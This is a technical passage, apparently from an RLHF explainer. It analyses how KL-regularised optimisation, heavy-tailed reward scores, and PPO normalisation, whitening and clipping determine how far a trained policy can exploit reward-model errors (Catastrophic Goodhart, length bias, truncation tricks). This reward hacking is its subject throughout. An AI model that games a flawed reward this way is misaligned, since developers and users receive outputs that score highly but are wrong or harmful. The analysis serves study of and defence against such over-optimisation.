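Suppose the reference policy's scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying its density by exp(r/β) and completing the square gives another Gaussian with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + σ²/β. The KL divergence between the two is therefore exactly σ²/(2β²).

With a spread of 1 and β = 0.05, the optimum's average score lies 20 standard deviations above the reference mean, at a KL of 200 nats. The reference policy would produce a score that high about three times in 10⁸⁹ outputs. The best of a million samples would typically lie just under five standard deviations above the mean. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) note in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that the maximum of n Gaussian scores grows only as σ√(2·log n). Reaching 20 standard deviations would therefore take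 about e²⁰⁰, or 7×10⁸⁶, samples.

An output gains probability only if its reward exceeds β·log Z, which is μ + σ²/(2β) for Gaussian scores. Here that threshold is ten standard deviations above the mean, so every output anyone has ever sampled from the reference policy would become less likely at the optimum.

Small departures from a Gaussian shape can change these numbers completely. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) expands the same expression, β·log E[exp(r/β)], as

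μ + σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) + κ₄/(24β³) + …,

where κ₃ and κ₄ are zero for a Gaussian and, at a spread of 1, equal the skewness and the excess kurtosis. The paper applies it to uncertainty about the score of a single output, but the algebra is the same for scores across outputs. At β = 0.05, the variance contributes 10 points. A skewness of 0.15 would contribute another 10, and so would an excess kurtosis of 0.03. With a thousand samples, the standard error of the kurtosis is about 0.15, so a developer could not detect a departure large enough to double the threshold.

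The optimum concentrates on scores σ/β standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of n sampled scores is about √(2·log n) standard deviations above it. As a rough rule, the samples are therefore informative about the optimum only if β is above σ/√(2·log n). This threshold is 0.23σ for ten thousand samples and 0.19σ for a million, so collecting more data barely lowers it.

Differences in spread can also outweigh differences in average quality. Yano and colleagues show that when Gaussian scores vary more among wrong answers than among correct ones, choosing the best-scoring of enough samples favours wrong answers, even if correct answers score higher on average. The tilted optimum behaves similarly, because a group with mean μ_g and spread σ_g has a log-amplification of μ_g/β + σ_g²/(2β²) − log Z. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average, and the spread is 1 for correct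 answers and 1.2 for wrong ones. Training then amplifies wrong answers more than correct ones when β is below 0.22. At β = 0.05, it multiplies the odds of a wrong answer over a correct one by about 3×10²⁹.

### When there is no optimum

The tilted optimum exists only if Z(x), the reference average of exp(r/β), is finite. Z(x) is finite at every β when scores are Gaussian, because the Gaussian tail falls faster than exp(r/β) grows.

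If the scores have an exponential tail, so that the probability of a score above r is e^(−r/s), the reference average of e^(score/β) is finite only when β is greater than s. With s = 1, the mean score is 1 under the reference and β/(β − 1) under the optimal policy, which is 2 at β = 2 and 11 at β = 1.1. The optimal policy's mean grows without limit as β approaches 1. At β = 1 or below, no policy is best, because another always has a better balance of score and penalty.

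Heavy tails, such as power laws, fall more slowly than any exponential, and for them Z(x) is infinite at every β.

Strictly speaking, none of this can happen to a language model with a maximum output length, because its scores have a finite range. A heavy-tailed distribution is still a useful description if the scores follow it over the whole range that matters for training. Z(x) is then finite, but a few extreme outputs account for nearly all of it.

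### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how heavy tails affect the KL penalty. It writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an output and X is the reward model's error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the catastrophic case, a policy earns an arbitrarily high reward but no more utility than the reference policy.

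Their central theorem is that, if the reference scores are heavy-tailed, some distribution has an arbitrarily high mean score and a KL from the reference arbitrarily close to zero. One can build it by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of scoring above t to c/t, while keeping the proportions among those outputs unchanged. This raises the mean by at least about c. The KL is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability rose, and this logarithm is at most log(1/P(r > t)), where P is the probability under the reference.

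For a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t rises. For example, if the tail follows the power law P(r > t) = t⁻³, with t equal to a million and c equal to 10, the policy moves one hundred-thousandth of its probability to scores that previously occurred once in 10¹⁸ outputs. This raises its mean score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats.

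| Tail of the reference scores | P(r > t) | β at which an optimum exists | Approximate KL cost of adding c points with scores above t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | about e^(−t²/(2σ²)) | every β | c·t/(2σ²), rises with t |
| Exponential | e^(−t/s) | above s | c/s, constant |
| Power law | t⁻³ | none | 3c·log(t)/t, falls to zero |

Kwa and colleagues also prove that when the scores have light tails, a limit on the KL limits the mean score, and the gain shrinks to zero as the KL does. If the scores are Gaussian, the largest gain for a given KL is σ√(2·KL), so a KL of 2 nats allows a gain of at most two standard deviations.

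A further theorem extends the heavy-tail result to language models. A language model generates text by appending one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any distribution over outputs there is a token-by-token policy that produces it. If the errors make the reward heavy-tailed while utility is light-tailed, there are policies whose reward goes to infinity as their KL divergence from the reference policy goes to zero, while their utility approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's.

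The optimistic result needs more assumptions. If error and utility are independent, their tails are lighter than any exponential, and utility has no upper limit, then the expected utility of the optimum grows without limit as β goes to zero. If the tails are not this light, there is no optimum once β is small enough. Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast when they model optimisation as keeping only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, expected utility grows without limit if the errors are independent and light-tailed, but returns to its original average if they are sufficiently heavy-tailed.

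The assumption that error is independent of utility is doubtful. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility follows a standard Gaussian and the error has a variance of 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The reward is unbiased at every level of utility and the errors are light-tailed, but the outputs with the highest rewards are mediocre ones with large errors. The expected utility of outputs above a reward threshold therefore returns to zero as the threshold rises. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that true quality eventually falls as training pushes the reward up. This kind of dependence could also explain their finding, even though open reward models appear to have light tails.

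Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that bad policies with low KL divergence exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find these policies, and that reward and divergence would more likely grow together under a KL penalty. They also note that the problem can't occur if the reward is bounded or light-tailed.

### What measurements of the tail have found

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with Gaussian and exponential distributions, and applied the Hill estimator, which should stabilize if the tail is heavy.

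The Pythia scores on random tokens looked approximately Gaussian, as did Starling's scores on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier and a tail heavier than a Gaussian's. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the result on Llama's texts because Llama is a more realistic reference policy, and they conclude that the reward models are consistent with light tails.

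Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of about −0.33 for Llama's texts, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats and would raise the average score by only 0.026 points. If the scores were Gaussian, the same KL divergence could raise the average by about five standard deviations.

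The mean-centred bound gives a stronger result for this sequence. It scores 2.57 points above the reference mean, so at β = 0.05 the optimum can multiply its probability by at most e⁵¹, or about 2×10²². Its reference probability is about 10⁻⁵⁸², so the optimum would still almost never produce it. β would have to be below 0.002 for the optimum to produce it 1 per cent of the time. This result applies only to the one sequence, and a large family of similar ones could have a much higher total probability.

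Kwa and colleagues say that their search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and cannot rule out a heavier tail. Also, light-tailed rewards only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too.

Later measurements mostly agree with theirs over the scores that sampling can reach. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to sample 5,000 completions of each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem, and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2. The score distributions were irregular overall, but a Gaussian tail fitted the top 20 per cent with R² values of 0.996 and 0.999. Nine further cases looked similar. If such a tail continued indefinitely, its fitted spread would determine the optimum at small β, and the spread of the whole distribution could be misleading. But 5,000 samples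 reach less than four standard deviations from the mean, and all the cases come from one small model on one kind of problem.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and finds that the scores for a single prompt need not be Gaussian, so claims about their overall shape call for more caution.

The most direct follow-up is *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavy by raising the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO at β = 1. With the KL penalty, the training reward kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and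 then collapsed. With a Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily, the stronger model's score levelled off.

The transformation preserves the order of the scores, so it leaves every rank cap unchanged. But it changes the scores' scale, so at the eighth power a score of 2 becomes 256. At a fixed β, this makes the penalty much weaker relative to the reward for high-scoring outputs, whatever the shape of the tail. The Rényi divergence is also never smaller than the KL divergence, so the same β gives a stronger penalty. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of heavy tails.

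In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack a Skywork reward model by feeding it raw token sequences without the prompt. Under the KL penalty, the scores of the outputs found in training developed a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian. The attack is artificial, but it suggests that a light tail on ordinary outputs doesn't guarantee a light tail on the outputs training finds.

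Low average error does not rule out such outputs either. In a LessWrong summary of a 2025 conference paper, Lukas explains that a reward model can be accurate on average and still give a very high score to a harmful answer written in a style that is very rare in its training data, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. The paper proves that optimising against such a model can produce a bad policy, even with regularisation. This is a worst-case result, and Lukas notes that deep learning often does better.

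With a small β, however, the error need not be large. Suppose every output to a prompt deserves a score of 0, and the reward model scores them all correctly except for one harmful output, which it scores 1.04. If the reference policy produces that output one time in a billion, the optimum at β = 0.05 produces it about half the time. The mistake adds about a billionth of a point to the average error under the reference policy, and a developer who drew a million samples from that policy would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing the output.

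## What do normalising and whitening the scores change in PPO?

A PPO pipeline can rescale the reward-model score before adding the KL penalty, the combined reward after adding it, or the advantages. Only the first changes the effective β, the weight of the penalty relative to the score, because later rescaling multiplies both by the same factor. But one common form of whitening also adds a constant to every token's reward, which can make the policy prefer shorter or longer outputs.

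The names of these operations vary. Here, normalisation means shifting and dividing the score of a whole output before the penalty is applied, and whitening means standardising token rewards or advantages within a batch. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses "normalization" to mean bounding the values between 0 and 1. Working out the effective β therefore requires checking where in the pipeline an operation happens.

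### One score on its way through the pipeline

The reward model returns one score per output, while PPO needs a reward for every token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to give the score to the last token and spread the KL penalty over all of them. The penalty on token t is β·k_t, where

k_t = log π(token t) − log π_ref(token t),

and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far. Summed over an output and averaged over the policy's outputs, k_t gives KL(π‖π_ref). A token that has become less likely than under the reference policy has a negative k_t and so earns a small bonus.

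Suppose output A in the running example has four tokens, and training has so far made each one e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely as under the reference policy. A as a whole is then e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. The table shows how A's score changes through a pipeline with every optional step switched on and β = 1. The batch statistics in the last three rows are invented for illustration.

| Step | Numbers for output A | What the step scales |
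|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 8 | – |
| Normalisation: subtract 2.05, divide by 1.16 | 5.13 | Score only |
| KL penalty of 0.5 per token | −0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 4.63 | Nothing |
| Token-reward whitening: batch mean 0.1, deviation 0.8 | −0.65, −0.65, −0.65, 5.76 | Score and penalty together, plus a shift of −0.025 per token |
| Advantage of the first token: the critic predicted 1.00 | 2.81 | Nothing |
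| Advantage whitening: batch mean 0, deviation 1.4 | 2.01 | Score and penalty together |

The advantage in the table is the sum of the token rewards minus the critic's prediction. PPO usually computes advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which mixes the rewards that followed with the critic's predictions at later tokens. A parameter λ sets the mixture, and λ = 1 gives the difference used in the table.

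Lambert's *Lecture 4* gives the same order for the steps it includes: score, per-token KL penalty, advantage, advantage whitening. He contrasts this with GRPO, which computes advantages from the scores alone and adds the KL penalty as a separate loss term, so scaling the advantages does not scale the penalty.

### Dividing by a fixed number

Fixed normalisation replaces the score r with (r − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a sample of scores, measured once. Subtracting m does not change the tilted optimum, and dividing by s has the same effect on it as multiplying β by s.

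In the running example, the reference policy's scores have a standard deviation of 1.16. Subtracting their mean and dividing by 1.16 turns 8, 3 and 1 into 5.13, 0.82 and −0.90. The reward range falls from 7 to 6.03, and at β = 1 the odds multiplier of A over C falls from 1,097 to about 416. A's final probability is 56 per cent instead of 73 per cent.

This makes β comparable between reward models. If one model's scores are twice another's, perhaps because it trained for longer, then s is also twice as large and both models give the same optimum for a given β. For example, when scores on a single prompt are Gaussian, the optimum's mean score is 1/β standard deviations above the reference mean, whichever reward model is used.

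Normalised scores are still unbounded, however. Even with a standard deviation of 1, an output's score can be far from the mean if the output is rare enough. The largest possible distance for an output with reference probability p is √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations, which is about 10 for p = 0.01 and more than 31,000 for a one-in-a-billion output. Normalisation therefore restricts rare outputs least, and these are the outputs a safety argument is most concerned with. Even for ordinary outputs, normalisation has only a modest effect when β is small. At β = 0.05, it reduces the odds multiplier of A over C from 6×10⁶⁰ to 2×10⁵².

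Dividing scores by their spread also discards the link between a point of score and the strength of people's preferences. If a reward model's scores on a dataset have a spread of only 0.1, a difference of 0.1, which is close to a tie, becomes a full point. The effective β falls to a tenth of the stated one, so training gives ten times as much weight to differences that people hardly notice.

The sample on which the developer measures s also matters. Most pipelines pool scores from many prompts, so each prompt's arbitrary offset, which is otherwise harmless, affects s. Suppose half the sample comes from the running example and half from a second prompt whose three scores are each 4 higher, so the differences between outputs are the same for both prompts. The pooled spread is then 2.31 rather than 1.16, and the odds multiplier of A over C at β = 1 drops to about 21. If the offset were 100,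 s would be 50 and the multiplier only 1.15.

### Dividing by a running estimate

Some pipelines update m and s during training, using outputs from the current policy. The effective β then changes as the policy changes, so training no longer has a single tilted optimum.

In the running example with β = 1, the first estimate of s, from the reference policy, is 1.16. The optimum for an effective β of 1.16 gives A a probability of 56 per cent, and its scores have a spread of 2.68 because some are very high and others very low. Dividing the scores by 2.68 makes the penalty relatively stronger, so the new optimum is less extreme, with a spread of 1.79. Repeating the calculation gives spreads of 2.33, then 1.95, and eventually about 2.09, where the policy and the estimate agree and A has a probability of 14 per cent.

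| Scores divided by | s | Odds multiplier of A over C at β = 1 | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1,097 | 0.73 |
| Reference spread on this prompt | 1.16 | 416 | 0.56 |
| Spread pooled with a prompt scoring 4 points higher | 2.31 | 21 | 0.11 |
| Spread of the current policy, once it has settled | 2.09 | 28 | 0.14 |

All four rows have the same reward model, reference policy and stated β.

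A running estimate can also weaken the penalty without limit. If β in this example is below about 0.42, the calculation never settles at a positive spread. The policy puts nearly all its probability on A, so the scores of the sampled outputs become almost equal and s shrinks. A smaller s lowers the effective β, which concentrates the policy further on A. In a real run, the estimate averages over many prompts and often over earlier batches, so the feedback would be much slower and might not matter. But the effective β still depends on s at each point in the run, so a developer who logs only β can't reconstruct it.

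*Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) reuses PPO's critic to guide text generation after training. Its method has to allow for reward models whose normalisation coefficients are unknown. The paper also notes that when a pipeline adjusts β during training, the final value is often lost.

### The argument that whitening cancels

Token-reward whitening comes after the penalty. OpenAI's original implementation subtracts the batch mean m from every token reward, divides by the batch standard deviation σ, and adds m back. (From here on, m and σ refer to token rewards, not to scores.) The new reward for a token is

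r̃_t = w·r_t + b, with w = 1/σ and b = m·(1 − 1/σ).

There is an argument that whitening the rewards changes nothing of substance. The return from token t is the sum of the rewards from there to the end, so whitening multiplies it by w and adds some constant b′. If the critic learns to predict returns on the new scale, its predictions also become w times the old ones plus b′. The advantage is the return minus the prediction, so b′ cancels and the new advantage is w times the old. Advantage whitening then divides by the standard deviation, which removes w. Changing the coefficient on the critic's loss can compensate for the change of scale there.

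The same reasoning applies to normalisation. Multiplying the score by w before adding the penalty is equivalent to leaving the score alone and dividing β by w, apart from an overall factor that cancels as before. A developer could therefore get the same result without normalisation by choosing a different β, but switching normalisation on without adjusting β does change the optimum.

The argument is right about the factor w. Whitening multiplies both the score and the penalty by w, so the effective β doesn't change. But the argument doesn't hold in general for b′. Whitening adds b to the reward for each remaining token, so with no discounting, b′ is b times the number of tokens still to come. That number is constant only if all outputs have the same length.

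### A preference for length

In one example, two outputs both score 3, but one is 20 tokens long and the other is 40. The policy produces each half the time and still equals the reference policy, so all penalties are zero. A batch with one of each has 60 token rewards, of which two are 3 and the rest are 0. Their mean m is 0.1 and their standard deviation σ is 0.54, so w is 1.86 and b is −0.086.

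| | 20-token output | 40-token output |
|---|---|---|
| Return before whitening | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Scaled score, w·3 | 5.57 | 5.57 |
| Total shift, b·T | −1.71 | −3.43 |
| Return after whitening | 3.86 | 2.14 |
| Critic's prediction at the start | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Advantage | +0.86 | −0.86 |

The reward model gives both outputs the same score, and before whitening both have an advantage of zero. But after whitening, PPO raises the probability of the short output and lowers that of the long one.

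A better critic does not help, because subtracting its prediction reduces the noise in the updates without changing which policy they favour. At the start of the text, the critic can at best predict the average return, 3.00. Later it can use what the policy has written to predict how many tokens are likely to follow. But it makes each prediction before the policy chooses whether to stop or continue, and the two choices lead to different numbers of further shifts.

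Dividing the whitened return by w shows what the policy is now maximising, in units of raw score:

r(x,y) + m·(σ − 1)·T − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

For fixed m and σ, the optimal policy is still a tilted one, but the score includes an extra m·(σ − 1) for every token. This multiplies the odds multiplier between two outputs by exp(m·(σ − 1)·(T₁ − T₂)/β). In the example, the longer output's 20 extra tokens lower its score by 0.92 points, which multiplies the odds of the shorter output by 2.5 at β = 1 and by about 10⁸ at β = 0.05. In a real run, m and σ change as the policy does, so these figures show the direction and strength of the pressure on length at one moment, not the final result.

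Each extra token lowers the return when the mean token reward, m, is positive and σ is below 1. If all outputs have about the same score and length, σ is below 1 when the score is less than roughly the square root of the length, which is common for scores of a few points and answers of more than a few dozen tokens. If m is negative instead, whitening favours longer outputs. Subtracting the mean without adding it back lowers the return by m per token, whatever σ is. Dividing by σ without any shift creates no length preference.

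The extra term can be larger than the reward itself. Suppose a 0/1 checker accepts half of all answers, and answers average 500 tokens. The mean token reward is then 0.001, σ is 0.032, and each token lowers an answer's total reward by about 0.00097 points. A 2,000-token answer therefore loses 1.84 points more than a 100-token answer, which is nearly twice the checker's whole range. A wrong 100-token answer would score −0.10, while a correct 2,000-token answer would score −0.94. Shifting the token rewards therefore changes the range of total rewards, even when the original range is exactly 1.

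One experiment fits this account. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts and compared runs with and without reward whitening. Whitening led to shorter summaries, which the GPT-3.5 judge preferred less often. Among summaries of similar length, the models trained with and without whitening performed about equally well. A pure length term would produce that pattern, because it doesn't change the odds between outputs of equal length.

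Huang and colleagues do not give a cause, though, and the cause in their case may be different. The whitening function printed in their paper does not exclude the padding that fills short outputs up to a fixed size. If their code also added b to the padding and counted it in the return, every output would receive the same total shift.

### How much the simplifications matter

The argument for cancellation rests on several simplifications, and they are not equally serious.

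This analysis assumes λ = 1 in GAE, while 0.95 is a common value. The assumption doesn't matter for the factor w, because GAE is linear in the rewards and the critic's predictions, so doubling both doubles the advantage. However, a smaller λ makes training depend more on the critic. At λ = 0.95, a prediction error at the last token has a weight of only 0.05 in the advantage of a token 60 places earlier, and the rest of the information has to come through the critic's predictions.

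In this argument, b′ depends on position, and the critic should learn to predict roughly how long outputs will be. This prediction removes the average shift, but the length preference comes from deviations from that average.

PPO often updates the critic several times on each batch, so by the later updates its predictions no longer match those used to compute the advantage. This mismatch affects how quickly the critic learns but does not directly affect the balance between score and penalty.

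Finally, w and b differ from batch to batch, so a critic trained on earlier batches predicts returns on a slightly wrong scale. Small batches also create a bias against rare, high scores, because a batch that contains one has a larger σ and so a smaller w. Suppose seven outputs have scores with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and an eighth scores 8. The standard deviation of all eight is 2.2, so scaling by it would give this batch less than half the weight of a batch with only ordinary outputs. Large batches mostly remove both problems.

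### Whitening the advantages

Advantage whitening subtracts the batch mean from every token's advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Lambert recommends it because it keeps updates similar in size across batches. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, uses it in PPO and describes it as important.

The advantage includes both the score and the penalty, so dividing it scales both equally and doesn't change the effective β. Shifting the rewards creates a length preference because the added constant accumulates over all later tokens, and the policy affects how many there are. Subtracting the mean from the advantages doesn't do this, because the constant applies only to its own token. There it pushes equally on the probability of every possible token, and since the probabilities must sum to 1, the pushes cancel on average.

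That holds when the loss sums over the tokens or divides that sum by a fixed number. Lambert's PPO code first averages over the tokens of each output, so the constant's weight depends on the output's length and the constant no longer averages out exactly. The effect should be small if the critic is accurate, because the mean advantage is then close to zero.

*REINFORCE++* (2025), a method without a critic, subtracts the KL penalty on the remaining tokens from the output's score to get the advantage. It then standardises the advantage over the whole batch, typically 1,024 outputs or more. According to the paper, the mean and standard deviation should be practically constant at that size. Standardising divides the score and the penalty by the same number, so the effective KL coefficient is still β.

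Advantage whitening makes it harder for training to settle at the optimum. At the optimum, the score minus β·log(π/π_ref) equals β·log Z for every output to a given prompt. In the running example at β = 1, A, B and C all have a return of 3.71 after the penalty, so with a perfect critic every advantage at the first token is zero. In practice, critic error and sampling noise produce nonzero advantages, and whitening magnifies them to a standard deviation of 1. The updates then stay large unless the learning rate falls, as it does in the linear schedule that Huang and colleagues use.

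Combining these operations can also make training unstable. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) varied the normalisation and clipping of rewards, advantages and critic values, and found that adjustments to the advantages conflicted with adjustments to the critic. Two configurations converged, one that scaled the rewards and clipped the critic's values, and one that normalised and clipped only the rewards and advantages. The paper advises against mixing the two.

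### How the practice developed

Later work followed the approach that Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used in 2019. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduced their code, they sampled responses from the pretrained language model, scored them, and chose a fixed gain and bias that gave the scores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They did this before and after training the reward model. The pretrained model was also the reference policy, so the scores were normalised by a fixed measure of their spread under that policy, pooled over prompts. The code then added the per-token penalty, whitened the token rewards while keeping their mean, and whitened the advantages.

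That code always generated responses of a fixed length (24 tokens in the stylistic tasks), so the shift b·T was the same for every response and the length effect could not arise. The problem appeared only when later projects applied the same whitening to outputs that could end early.

Ziegler and colleagues also let β adapt. In the stylistic tasks it started at 0.15, and a controller raised it when the measured KL was above a target of 6 nats and lowered it when the KL was below. The scale of the scores then has little influence on the result, because if all scores double, β eventually doubles too and the effective β returns to where it was. For Gaussian scores with a spread of 1 on every prompt, an optimum at 6 nats corresponds to a β of about 0.29, nearly twice the starting value. The mean score at that optimum is about 3.5 standard deviations above the reference mean.

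In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI changed the procedure for their work on summarisation. As Huang and colleagues quote them, they shifted the scores so that the dataset's human-written reference summaries averaged 0, which sets only the offset, not the scale. OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT in 2022, but with labellers' demonstrations averaging 0. Meta returned to adjusting the scale for Llama 2 in 2023. Its paper describes "whitening" the final scores, which is normalisation in the sense used here, to balance them against the KL penalty.

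| Project | What it adjusted before the penalty | Samples used |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Offset and scale | Responses from the pretrained model |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Offset only | Human-written reference summaries |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Offset only | Labellers' demonstrations |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Scale, through whitening of the scores | Not specified |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | Offset only | Human-written reference summaries |

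When only the offset is adjusted, the reward model's own scale determines the effect of β. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on the same data and report score standard deviations of 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91, from smallest model to largest. They used β = 0.05 for all three, so a difference of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 7×10¹¹ with the middle model and 4×10¹⁶ with the largest. The standard deviations do not rise steadily with model size, so a developer could not have used size to predict them.

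The offset is harmless only as long as the pipeline compares real scores with one another. Huang and colleagues suspect that Stiennon and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to summaries that lacked an end-of-text token, a trick meant to discourage unfinished text. Whether −1 is a penalty depends on the offset. In two examples from Huang and colleagues, the largest reward model gives the supervised model's summaries −3.4 and −4.0. An unfinished summary with a score of −1 would score 2.4 points above the better of the two, which at β = 0.05 multiplies its odds by about 10²¹. Current TRL instead subtracts a fixed penalty from the score, which has the same effect whatever the offset, though its strength still depends on the scale of the scores.

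### What the libraries do by default

TRL began as a close copy of Ziegler and colleagues' method. An early version of Hugging Face's *Trainer* documentation lists an adaptive β starting at 0.2, with the same target of 6. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documents the July 2026 version, which is based on the reproduction by Huang and colleagues and has moved to the library's experimental section. This version uses a fixed β of 0.05 and puts the penalty in the reward. It leaves reward whitening off and lists no option for normalising scores, so the effective β is 0.05 in the units of whatever reward model the user loads.

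OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* for version 0.10.2 states that the library also puts the penalty in the reward by default, with an initial coefficient of 0.01. Normalisation is optional and uses a running mean and standard deviation of the raw scores. With it on, one standard deviation is worth a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 3×10⁴³, whenever the running estimate matches the actual spread. By default, the library also clamps scores to between −10 and 10 and divides advantages by their standard deviation.

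One of its options lets a user multiply the score of an output that hits the length limit by a factor between 0 and 1. The effect depends on the offset, because this lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. At a factor of 0.5, a truncated output's score rises from −3 to −1.5. At β = 0.01, that multiplies its odds relative to a finished output that also scored −3 by e¹⁵⁰.

In an older release of verl, a widely used library for reasoning models, the KL penalty in the reward is off by default. If switched on, its coefficient starts at 0.001 and can be fixed or adaptive. The alternative, a KL term in the loss, is also off by default in verl's *Config Explanation*. A PPO run that changes neither setting has no KL penalty, so the range bound does not apply to it. With the in-reward penalty on at 0.001, unrescaled scores from a 0/1 checker give an odds multiplier of e¹⁰⁰⁰, about 2×10⁴³⁴.

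## What do clipping, squashing and ranking the scores change?

Normalised scores still have no upper or lower limit. A pipeline can impose limits by cutting scores off at fixed values (reward clipping), passing them through a function that levels off (squashing), or replacing each score with its rank among the reference policy's outputs. Fixed clipping, a sigmoid and ranking all give a known reward range, so exp(reward range / β), the limit on how much training can amplify an output's probability, is also known. At common values of β, this limit is still extremely large. Ranking also gives a tighter limit of about 1/β on the amplification of any output.

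### Clipping to fixed limits

Reward clipping replaces every score above c with c and every score below −c with −c. The reward range is then at most 2c for any reward model and any text, so the tilted optimum can multiply the probability of an output by at most exp(2c/β). This bound requires no sampling and no assumption about the tail of the score distribution.

Clipping the running example at ±5 changes the scores from 8, 3 and 1 to 5, 3 and 1. At β = 1, A's probability at the optimum falls from 73 per cent to 12 per cent, and its amplification falls from about 73 to about 12. The guaranteed constant, e¹⁰ or about 22,000, is much looser because no output to this prompt scores near −5.

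The constant grows very quickly as β falls. OpenRLHF's default limits of ±10 and initial β of 0.01 give a constant of e²⁰⁰⁰, or about 4×10⁸⁶⁸. To keep the constant at or below 1,000, c must be at most 3.45β, which is 0.17 at β = 0.05. Clipping would then move nearly every score to one of the two limits, so the reward would preserve little more than the score's sign.

Clipping gives all outputs above the ceiling the same score, so the odds between them stay as they were under the reference policy. With raw scores, the text with a score of 20 and a reference probability of 10⁻¹² dominated the running example at β = 0.5. With clipping at ±5, that text and A both score 5, so the text stays ten billion times rarer than A however small β is. At β = 0.5, its probability is about 5×10⁻¹¹. Clipping removes whatever an output scored above the ceiling, whether the output is an excellent answer or a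 reward-model error.

A ceiling that the reference policy often reaches gives a much tighter limit. The rank cap on an output's amplification is 1/p, where p is the share of reference outputs that score at least as well. After clipping, p is at least the share of reference outputs that reach the ceiling. If a developer samples 10,000 outputs to a prompt and sets the ceiling at the score that 1 per cent of them reach, no output to that prompt can become more than about 100 times as likely, at any β. The developer doesn't need to know how high the scores above the ceiling go. But training can no longer favour the best outputs within that top 1 per cent.

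A ceiling on raw scores has to be set separately for each prompt, because each prompt's scores have their own offset. Subtracting the score of a reference output for the same prompt removes this offset before clipping.

### Limits that move with the policy

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several transforms of the score. One clips scores to between μ − s and μ + s, where μ and s are their running mean and standard deviation. This limits the reward range to at most 2s at any moment, but the bound isn't fixed because μ and s change as the policy changes.

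In the running example, the reference policy's scores have a mean of 2.05 and a standard deviation of 1.16, so the first limits are 0.89 and 3.21. A's score becomes 3.21, just above B's, and at β = 1 the optimum gives A a probability of 2 per cent. But the new policy's scores have a different mean and standard deviation, so the limits move. If training reaches each optimum before the limits change, the upper limit rises to 3.87, then 4.02, then 4.23, and passes 8 after about 25 updates, after which it no longer affects A's score. If the statistics change gradually instead, the limits settle near 2.8 and 8.7, where A has a probability of 62 per cent, compared with 73 per cent without clipping.

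Min–max scaling also uses running statistics. It subtracts the lowest score so far and divides by the gap between the highest and lowest, which puts every score between 0 and 1. As long as those two extremes stay the same, this just amounts to dividing by a fixed number. In the running example, it gives scores of 1, 0.29 and 0, and raises the effective β to 7β.

When the policy reaches higher scores, the gap between the minimum and maximum scores widens and the effective β rises further. The gap never narrows, so min–max scaling avoids the feedback loop in which a shrinking standard deviation can weaken the penalty.

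### Clipping before or after normalisation

When a pipeline both clips and normalises scores, the order can change the results greatly. In the running example, clipping the raw scores at ±5 and then normalising them gives 2.87, 0.94 and −0.98, and A's probability at β = 1 is 11 per cent. Normalising first gives 5.13, 0.82 and −0.90. Clipping at ±5 then lowers A's score by only 0.13, and its probability is 53 per cent. Limits of ±5 on the normalised scores correspond to raw scores of −3.75 and 7.85.

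Clipping to [−c, c] after normalisation also guarantees a reward range of at most 2c on the scale that β refers to, even if the mean and standard deviation change during training. The guarantee is weaker if normalisation comes last, because the range is then 2c/s, where s is the standard deviation of the clipped scores. With a running estimate of s, the range can grow without limit, since s approaches zero as more of the policy's outputs reach the ceiling.

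### Squashing with a sigmoid

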